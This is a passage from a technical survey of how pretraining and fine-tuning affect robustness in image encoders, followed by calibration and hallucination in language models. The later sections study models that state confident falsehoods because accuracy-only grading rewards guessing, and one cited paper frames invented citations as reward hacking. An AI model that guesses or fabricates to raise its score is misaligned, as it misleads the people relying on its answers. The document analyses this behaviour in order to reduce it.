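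The control was weaker on CIFAR-10. With examples meant to make the model discard blur, the $R^2$ for predicting blur fell from 0.92 to 0.69. SimCLR, a fixed contrastive encoder, discarded more of this information, with an $R^2$ of 0.37. The main experiments measure classification and the prediction of changes, but not accuracy on corrupted, shifted or attacked images.

Later methods differ mainly in where they store the information that invariance would remove. The relevant property is equivariance, which *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) defines by

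$$f(T(x;a)) = \phi_T\big(f(x),\,a\big).$$

A representation is equivariant if changing the image by $T$ with parameters $a$ changes the representation in a predictable way $\phi_T$. Invariance is the special case where $\phi_T$ leaves the representation unchanged. *seq-JEPA* (2025) learns an invariant and an equivariant representation in the same model, from a series of views and the changes between them. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) encourages equivariance in a transformer's middle layers, where each patch still has its own vector, and keeps the final vector invariant.

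*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies Xiao and colleagues' subspaces to music, where a system that ignores pitch shifts would be little use for identifying a key. *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models* (2026) adds subspaces to speech models after pretraining and penalizes similarity between the subspaces. This method would suit a developer who can't repeat pretraining.

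### Choosing the setting for unfamiliar conditions

An adjustable encoder helps with safety only if someone can find the right setting before a failure occurs. Xiao and colleagues' results show why ordinary training data may not be enough to find that setting. They trained one LooC++ encoder with colour, rotation and texture subspaces, then gave linear heads different parts of its representation.

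| Parts given to the head | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant subspace only | 78.5 | 48.0 |
| With colour | 79.7 | 47.1 |
| With rotation | 81.5 | 52.6 |
| With texture | 80.3 | 44.1 |
| With all three | 82.2 | 48.0 |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would use all three subspaces and lose 4.6 points on corrupted images compared with using the rotation subspace alone. Texture is a strong cue in clean photographs, so the head learns to rely on it, but noise or blur destroys that cue. Objects in ImageNet are rarely upside down, and corruption doesn't change their orientation, so rotation features remain useful.

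Chavhan and colleagues' method and fine-tuning have the same weakness, because both minimise the loss on the training examples. If all the training slides come from one scanner, colour may predict the diagnosis well, and nothing in the loss pushes the colour entry towards invariance. A second scanner with a different tint would then cause errors that invariance to colour could have prevented.

A few labelled slides from the second scanner might be enough to correct it, since there are only two to seven entries to adjust. Chavhan and colleagues' method worked well with one to five labelled images per class, but in those experiments the test images came from the same source as the labelled ones.

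## How adaptation changes what pretraining gave

Most developers fine-tune all the weights of an ordinary encoder on their own data rather than use one with adjustable invariances. This usually raises accuracy on similar data, and Hesse and colleagues found that fine-tuned self-supervised encoders were also more robust on average than those with linear probes. But fine-tuning can remove robustness that the pretrained features had.

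### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this loss with a very simple network. The encoder is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ into features $Bx$, the head is a vector $v$, and the prediction is $\hat{y} = v^\top Bx$. With squared error, the gradient for the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top.$$

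If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ for all $i$ and $(\nabla_B L)\,u = 0$, so fine-tuning never changes $Bu$, the features for that direction. In the directions that the training inputs cover, the features keep changing while the predictions are wrong. A new head starts from random weights or zeros, so its early errors are large, and the encoder changes a lot while the head is still learning. The finished head fits the changed features, but inputs outside the training directions still get the old features, which the head does not fit.

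Suppose the correct output is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pretraining has produced one perfect feature, $h = x_1 + x_2$. All the training inputs have $x_2 = 0$. A linear probe, which outputs $vh$, learns $v = 2$, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and can also change the feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. The weight $b_2$ gets no gradient and stays at 1. With very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ grow together so that $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends when $v b_1 = 2$. That gives $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$, so the network computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. It fits the training data perfectly, but its coefficient on $x_2$ is 37.5% too low. Stopping early would make this worse, because $v$ would still be below 1.25.

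Kumar and colleagues prove that, with good pretrained features and a large enough shift, such an error exists at every stage of fine-tuning. Their lower bound on it grows with

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|,$$

which measures how poorly the starting head $v_0$ matches the best head $v_\star$. On familiar data, fine-tuning has the advantage if the pretrained features are imperfect, because it can correct them and a probe can't.

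### A linear probe before fine-tuning

The bound suggests starting from a better head, so Kumar and colleagues first train a linear probe on the frozen encoder, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the example above, the probe leaves no errors, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Their proof covers only perfect features, for which a probe alone would be enough, so the case for this method depends on their experiments, which covered ten distribution shifts and used encoders pretrained with CLIP or MoCo.

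| Adaptation | Familiar data, average (%) | Shifted data, average (%) | From sketches to other styles (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning beat the probe on only two of the shifted sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers designed them to resemble the original data. Without the task that starts from sketches, the average gap shrinks from 6.9 to 5.0 points. The probe still scored higher, 67.1% against 61.3%, when the researchers used shifted test data to choose when to stop fine-tuning.

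The test of the mechanism is less decisive. In Living-17, a model learns animal types from some subtypes, such as black bears, and is tested on others, such as polar bears. Fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as expected, but under the simple theory the features for the new directions would not move at all. When a probe was trained first, fine-tuning moved both by about 0.001.

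With other encoders, full fine-tuning can be more accurate than linear probing on shifted data. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a transformer with supervised ImageNet-21k pretraining in seven ways and tested it on DomainNet, which shows the same objects in photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles. Full fine-tuning had the highest average accuracy on unseen styles, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. The quality of the features may explain the conflict, because features that already handle a new style poorly have little robustness to lose. When Kumar and colleagues used an older MoCo encoder that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, fine-tuning also beat linear probing on the shifted Living-17 images, by 71% to 66%.

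Training a probe before fine-tuning may also just delay the distortion. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a task that needs one feature the encoder lacks. The probe compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. As fine-tuning learns the missing feature, those weights have to change, and the existing features change with them. In a simulation with 20 pretrained features and one new one, fine-tuning after a probe distorted the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did. Using a much lower learning rate for the encoder than for the head almost prevented the distortion. However, Kumar and colleagues found that starting from a probe worked better on Living-17 than using a higher learning rate for the head, so the simulation results may not carry over to real images.

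### Three tasks and six measures

Better accuracy under distribution shift doesn't guarantee better results on other safety measures. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared the same three ways of adapting a model on a wider set of metrics. The paper used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo on ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and Living-17, and CLIP's ResNet-50 for DomainNet sketches. The attack was PGD with ten steps, and the unfamiliar images came from seven sets, ranging from random noise to house numbers and photographs of places. The table gives averages over three seeds. Calibration error is root mean square, measured on familiar images.

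| Task | Adaptation | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Corrupted (%) | Attacked (%) | Calibration error | Unfamiliar images, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probe | 91.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.041 | 0.62 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.4 | 87.5 | 74.3 | 2.3 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| | Probe, then fine-tuning | 94.4 | 86.8 | 69.2 | 0.2 | 0.048 | 0.65 |
| DomainNet | Probe | 89.1 | 80.1 | 60.2 | 17.7 | 0.036 | 0.87 |
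| | Full fine-tuning | 76.1 | 45.2 | 51.9 | 41.6 | 0.163 | 0.88 |
| | Probe, then fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.9 | 63.4 | 19.3 | 0.043 | 0.90 |
| Living-17 | Probe | 95.2 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 23.5 | 0.069 | 0.99 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 95.2 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 | 0.113 | 0.98 |
| | Probe, then fine-tuning | 96.4 | 82.6 | 74.3 | 21.4 | 0.022 | 0.99 |

Full fine-tuning did best on every measure for CIFAR-10, but worst on four of the six for DomainNet. Fine-tuning after a probe did best on Living-17 except under adversarial attack. Trivedi and colleagues relate these differences to how much the encoder has to change. The Living-17 photographs come from ImageNet, which the encoder had already trained on, so its features needed almost no adjustment. CIFAR-10's tiny images look different from ImageNet's, so a probe on the unchanged features starts at a disadvantage.

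The two kinds of fine-tuning differ in learning rate as well as in starting head. On DomainNet, the rate was 0.0003 for full fine-tuning and 0.0000003 after a probe, a thousand times lower. Both rates came from a search, and a random head could hardly learn at the lower one. Still, much of the protection may come from the tiny steps that a good head makes possible.

The perfect AUROC on CIFAR-10 needs checking. The best CIFAR-10 detector in Hendrycks and colleagues' self-supervision paper averaged 0.962 over a similar range of images. If the researchers resized or stored the image sets differently, that difference alone could produce perfect separation, regardless of what the images show. The result still shows how much adaptation can change a detection score, since all three models started from the same encoder.

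The gain in adversarial accuracy on DomainNet is equally hard to explain. Fine-tuning raised it from 17.7% to 41.6% while clean accuracy fell by 13 points, and feature distortion gives no reason to expect the gain. A stronger attack might remove some of it, as AutoAttack did for the fine-tuned encoders in Hesse and colleagues' comparison. The result may also depend on when training stops. Li and colleagues attacked their models throughout fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a 256-class photo dataset. Adversarial accuracy rose to about 25% after 400 steps, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy climbed to around 90%, so a developer who stopped at the best clean accuracy would miss the most robust model.

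Calibration on familiar images can also be misleading. On Living-17, fine-tuning after a probe gave the lowest calibration error on familiar images, 0.022, but the highest on shifted ones, 0.126, compared with 0.071 for full fine-tuning. One possible cause is the size of the head's weights. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) shows that training a probe first enlarges these weights. Larger weights reduce feature distortion, but they also spread the class scores further apart and can make a model overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant $T$, can correct this without changing any prediction. But choosing $T$ on familiar Living-17 images would have corrected almost nothing, because the calibration error there was already low.

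### The preference for simple features

When several features are useful, neural networks tend to rely on those that allow a simple decision rule, even if more complex ones would be more reliable. Feature distortion doesn't explain this preference in fine-tuned networks. Trivedi and colleagues call the preference simplicity bias and suspect that it is a second cause of the losses.

They tested it with "dominoes", images that join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset. The photograph determines the label. Each class also has its own digit, such as 2 for birds, which matches the photograph in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Digits are much easier to tell apart than birds and trucks. The test images below pair random digits with photographs from a different source, so a model that relies on digits will usually be wrong.

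| Adaptation | 95% match in training | 99% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |
| Training from scratch | 18.2% | 12.0% | 10.6% |

When the digits still matched the photographs in testing, full fine-tuning scored at least 97.9%. The fine-tuned model relied on the digits and largely stopped using the photographs, although its encoder started with good features for the photographs. Fine-tuning after a probe did best when 5% of the training images broke the pattern, but did slightly worse than the probe alone when few or none did.

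The probe's 77.0% is surprising because, with a perfect match, the digit predicts the label as well as the photograph does. In the similar test by Shi and colleagues, heads on frozen self-supervised encoders fell to chance after training on perfectly matched images. Their encoders had learned from the joined images themselves, whereas Trivedi and colleagues' encoder had learned from ImageNet photographs and probably had far better features for animals and vehicles than for digits. Whether a feature is simple for a head to use therefore seems to depend on what the encoder already computes.

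The dominoes results show that full fine-tuning can learn a shortcut, but not that shortcuts caused the losses on real data. On DomainNet, the fine-tuned model had high training accuracy and much lower test accuracy. Trivedi and colleagues read this as a sign of shortcuts, but ordinary overfitting would produce the same gap, and nobody identified a particular simple feature in the sketches that the model relied on.

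### How far better probes help

If fine-tuning stays close to the probe, a probe that relies less on simple features should give a better final model. Trivedi and colleagues tried three ways to train one. Virtual adversarial training looks for the small change $\delta$ to the representation $h$ that alters the prediction most, and penalises the alteration:

$$\min_g\; L(g(h), y) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid h)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid h+\delta)\big),$$

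where KL measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are. The second method uses changes that make the prediction as uncertain as possible. The third trains several sparse probes and averages their weights, so that the result doesn't depend on one small set of features.

On the dominoes, all three methods raised accuracy with random digits by at least 2 points over an ordinary probe followed by fine-tuning. The gains on real tasks were uneven. For CIFAR-10, virtual adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 69.2% to 74.4% and AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83, but calibration error on familiar images rose from 0.048 to 0.071. Adversarial accuracy stayed below 0.3% with all three methods. The gains were small on DomainNet and almost zero on Living-17.

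Augmentation during fine-tuning did more for corrupted images than the new probes. *Exploring the Design of Adaptation Protocols for Improved Generalization* (2022), an earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, tested AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image. Using AugMix in fine-tuning after an ordinary probe raised corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.0% to 78.3%. Adding virtual adversarial training to the probe raised it to 81.4%, the same as full fine-tuning with AugMix. The combination was more accurate than full fine-tuning with AugMix on shifted images, at 91.3% against 86.3%, but worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Using CutMix after a probe instead, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, lowered the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images to 0.27, far worse than chance.

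### Low-rank updates

Another way to protect pretrained features is to restrict how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + UV^\top,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have $r$ columns each. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns and $r = 32$, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about a million.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, compared low-rank updates with full fine-tuning on image forensics, where a model has to mark the edited parts of a photograph. Their score is F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the edited pixels and marks few others. These are the results for DINOv3 encoders of three sizes, with the better of two ranks for the low-rank updates:

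| Encoder | Large training mix: low-rank | Large training mix: full | 5,123 training images: low-rank | 5,123 training images: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.221 |
| Base | 0.780 | 0.726 | 0.613 | 0.110 |
| Large | 0.847 | 0.826 | 0.774 | 0.681 |

Low-rank updates outperformed full fine-tuning in all six comparisons, and by much more when data were scarce. They also gave the large encoder the best average scores on noisy, blurred and recompressed images. Yu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning overwrites forensic information from pretraining, but the learning rate is also a plausible explanation. Both methods used 0.0003, which is high for updating every weight of a large pretrained network, and some of the full fine-tuning runs were unstable. Low-rank training could fail too. On the small dataset, the base encoder scored only 0.350 with rank 32,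 compared with 0.613 with rank 64.

Other tests show that low-rank updates don't always protect robustness. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet at a time and measured accuracy on the other seven. For CLIP and SigLIP transformers with heads computed from text, low-rank updates lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. With a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images, the loss was 52.5 points with low-rank updates and 37.4 with full fine-tuning. Training fewer weights limits how the network can change, but the change can still be large.

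### How much credit pretraining deserves

Hwang and colleagues' results also show that adaptation can reverse the ranking of pretraining methods. The table compares two transformers of the same size. One was pretrained on LAION-2B with CLIP's objective and then trained on ImageNet labels, and the other was trained only on ImageNet. Each figure is the model's starting accuracy plus the average change Hwang and colleagues report.

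| Adaptation | LAION-2B (%) | ImageNet only (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 42.7 | +18.8 |
| Linear probe | 59.5 | 43.4 | +16.1 |
| Low-rank updates | 57.9 | 43.6 | +14.3 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 24.4 | 45.0 | −20.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.4 | 44.0 | −20.6 |

A random head can't be the cause here, because both models already had heads trained on ImageNet, which may also be why starting with a probe hardly helped. The learning rate and optimiser mattered far more. When the optimiser was changed to AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost only 4.8 points. That would leave it at about 56.7%, probably still ahead of the ImageNet model. Hwang and colleagues found that CLIP models with more pretraining data generally lost more robustness, but whether the loss reverses the ranking depends on how carefully the developer fine-tunes.

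The fine-tuning data may also change the ranking. John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, attacked three ImageNet networks after fine-tuning. Under the mildest PGD attacks, ResNet-50 was the most accurate of the three on CIFAR-10, at 49.4%, and the least accurate on handwritten digits, at 59.0%, where MobileNet scored 91.1%. This evidence is weak, partly because the attacks were probably far from the worst case. The strongest could change each pixel by half the brightness range, yet ResNet-50 still classified 23.2% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. All three networks also had supervised pretraining, so the study doesn't compare objectives.

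If one pretraining objective yields better robustness than another with a linear probe but worse robustness after full fine-tuning, no single number can summarize how the choice of objective affects robustness. A good probe result is evidence that the representation contains useful information, but it doesn't establish that a fine-tuned model will use it. Similarly, a language model's refusals can weaken after fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

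The domino experiments include a network trained from scratch, so they allow a rough estimate of how much of pretraining's benefit survives full fine-tuning. With a 95% match between digits and photographs, pretraining raised accuracy over training from scratch by 60.9 points with a probe and by 42.0 points with full fine-tuning, so about 69% of the benefit remained. With a perfect match, only about 25% remained. Pretraining therefore still helped in both cases, even after a damaging adaptation. To measure the remaining benefit on a real task, researchers would have to adapt each encoder the way they intend to deploy it and train the same network from scratch on the same data.

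## Next-token prediction, calibration and false statements

Early work on text found benefits similar to those reported for images. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared pretrained transformers such as BERT with older text models on seven datasets. The transformers lost much less accuracy when the text came from a new source. They were also better at detecting unfamiliar text, while many of the older models did worse than chance. Larger transformers were not always more robust, but more varied pretraining text could improve robustness. Because the transformers differed from the older models in architecture as well as pretraining, the results don't show what BERT's objective contributed.

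A model that writes its own answers can also fail by stating something false. Next-token prediction tends to produce probabilities that match how often the model is right, but it also trains the model to supply specific facts it has no way of knowing.

### Why log loss leads to calibration

Suppose an answer is correct with probability $q$ and a model gives it probability $p$. The expected log loss and its slope are

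$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}.$$

The slope is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. Statisticians call a loss with this property a proper scoring rule. Many plausible losses lack it. For example, if the loss were the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, its expected value for $q = 0.6$ would be $0.6(1-p) + 0.4p = 0.6 - 0.2p$. This is lowest at $p = 1$, so training would push the model towards complete certainty.

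If a model gives its answers a probability of 70% on a group of questions but is right only 60% of the time, its average log loss is $0.6 \times 0.357 + 0.4 \times 1.204 = 0.696$. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. This correction only requires multiplying the answer's probability by 0.643 and rescaling the total to 1, which gives $0.45/(0.45+0.30) = 0.60$.

Calibration requires much less than reaching the lowest possible loss, which no real model does. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model's predictions are close to calibrated if no simple, smooth adjustment of them would lower the loss by much. Conversely, if a model is nearly calibrated, such adjustments would lower its loss only a little.

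### From tokens to answers

In a multiple-choice question, a single token is the whole answer, so calibration over tokens is enough. A free answer can take many forms, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, each with its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore group responses by meaning. If $B(z)$ is the meaning of response $z$ to question $x$, the model's probability for answer $k$ is

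$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Researchers have estimated a model's confidence in its most common answer to a question by sampling 50 responses. If 35 of them give Paris as the answer, however they word it, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. If the model is calibrated over answers, about 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of its confidence, such as changing every 70% to 60%, would lower its log loss. They assume that pretraining has made every such improvement the network can easily learn.

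It is less obvious which adjustments are easy, because the model writes one token at a time. To make all Paris-type answers less likely, it has to start by changing the probability of the first token. Let $g(z_{\le i})$ be the probability that a response beginning with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_i$ will end up giving the model's most likely answer. Multiplying the probability of that answer by $e^\tau$ changes the next-token probabilities to

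$$p'(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\big[1 + (e^\tau - 1)\,g(z_{\le i})\big].$$

With $e^\tau = 0.643$, the formula multiplies the weight of "Paris" as a first token by 0.643, because that token settles the answer. It leaves the weight of "Rome" unchanged and multiplies that of "The" by 0.75 if 70% of responses beginning with "The" go on to say Paris. The network can make this adjustment only if it can estimate $g$, which means predicting its own answer before writing it. Nakkiran and colleagues have only partial proofs for this part of the theory, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

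Over 650 tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. The tests used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. Models that had only been pretrained were almost always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones.

Post-training often made the models overconfident. The clearest comparison is between versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its calibration remained fairly good after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, which still uses log loss. It became much worse after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones and does not use a proper scoring rule. This fits the theory well, but the comparison covers only one line of models.

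Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, also worsened calibration on maths problems. A model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem until it has done the working. On grade-school problems, the pretrained models became underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small low-rank updates to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, for five Qwen models and all three styles of response. Calibration was better where the prediction was more accurate.

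Image classifiers are trained with the same log loss as language models but are sometimes badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of language models usually stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise, while developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves. A proper scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee calibration if training continues after the loss on new data has stopped falling.

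The questions also have to resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Log loss rewards a model for matching what people write, and people often write false things about these subjects.

### False statements from a calibrated model

Suppose the pretraining text gives many people's birthdays, and a model has to complete "Ana Ruiz was born on" for someone who does not appear in that text. The loss is lowest if the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365. But a model that samples from them writes a specific date, which is wrong 99.7% of the time. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid this error, but it would give the dates in the training text a probability of zero, which would make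 its log loss infinite.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general argument about hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements. They divide all plausible texts into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$, and assume that the pretraining text contains no errors at all. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Any language model can serve as a classifier of validity. The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Its test set is half pretraining text and half errors drawn at random.
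2. If an error lies above the threshold, the classifier wrongly accepts it. This adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the classifier's error rate, but the model generates that text with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, at least twice as much.
3. If a valid text lies below the threshold, the classifier wrongly rejects it. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the pretraining distribution. The valid ones can take up at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, so the rest must go to errors.
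4. Together, these steps give

$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their probability in the pretraining distribution.

5. Log loss keeps $\delta$ small. If the model gave these texts too much or too little probability, rescaling all of them by one factor would lower the loss, as in the correction from 70% to 60%.
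6. Some facts follow no pattern, so no classifier can recognise the true ones it has not seen. The misclassification rate for such facts is high, and so is the rate at which the model generates errors.

To estimate that rate, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing: the share of observations that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements would concern people the model has not seen. A calibrated model states such birthdays about as often as the text does, and nearly always gets them wrong. Writing $s$ for the share of facts that appear once, $N$ for the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ for the number of wrong answers to question $c$, they prove that with 99% probability

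$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

In Kalai and colleagues' summary, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% appear only once in the training data. With 364 wrong dates for each person and $\delta = 0$, the formula gives 18.0% for 100 million training examples and only 7.7% for a million, so the summary is accurate only for very large datasets. By the same argument, models should make few errors of this kind on country capitals, which appear many times, or on spelling, which follows patterns.

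The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of known answers that answered "I don't know" to any other question would never hallucinate. In a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems to recommend the opposite. It describes confident hallucinations as a form of miscalibration and calls for making calibration a main target of training.

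The disagreement is mostly about what "calibrated" means. Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if it produces statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model's confidence matches its correctness. A model that declines to guess birthdays is not calibrated in the first sense but can be in the second. Nakkiran and colleagues' results suggest that pretrained models often have the information needed to decline. Fifty samples of Ana Ruiz's birthday would give many different dates, which indicates low confidence, but a reader who sees only one sample can't tell.

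### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to express this uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always has the higher expected score. If a wrong answer instead costs $t/(1-t)$ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

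$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, and an answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers simply as right or wrong.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per 100 questions against −56.2 for o4-mini.

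In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each question twice and keeps its first answer only if it judges the two consistent. The table gives average scores per question without and with this check.

| Model | Accuracy | One-point penalty, not stated in the question | One-point penalty, stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
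| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score that included a penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty also helped on its own, but with stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering.

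These results show that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes without separating them empirically. The paper compares questions about obscure but real material with unanswerable questions. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest answer is different.

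Changing the reward is a more direct test. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold and tested them on hard maths problems. Errors fell quickly as the threshold rose. With a threshold of zero, the models were about as accurate as one trained only to be correct. The paper also reports no errors at a threshold of 1, which a model could achieve by never answering. The accuracy at a threshold of zero is better evidence that training can reward abstention without making a model less capable, at least in maths.

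### Where the argument is weaker

The bound allows a poorly calibrated model to make fewer errors but doesn't guarantee that it will. In simulations with artificial facts, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucinations rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, worsened calibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used the same kind of simulation to study differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any single example. Private training also worsened calibration, but it increased hallucinations.

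Using an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the essential condition is whether a model produces statements absent from its training data, not whether it is calibrated. A model that produces such statements will very probably produce false ones, and more data alone doesn't remove the problem. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it has never seen.

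Models often invent references even though books and articles usually appear in many places online, so facts that appear only once are a weaker explanation for these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops an explanation based on limited memory that doesn't assume calibration. It considers a system that has to decide whether a statement belongs to a fixed set of facts, and concludes that making the best use of limited memory leads to hallucination. If limited memory is the main cause of invented references, a larger model or access to a database may help more than a new pretraining objective.

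### Masked and diffusion objectives

Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on predicting tokens from left to right. It applies to any model that learns the distribution of text. Masked diffusion models start from a text in which every token is hidden and fill it in over several steps. Their training also uses log loss, applied to the hidden tokens $M$ of a partly hidden text $\tilde{x}$ and usually weighted by how much of the text is hidden:

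$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}).$$

A birthday that appears nowhere in the training data is as unpredictable under this objective as under next-token prediction.

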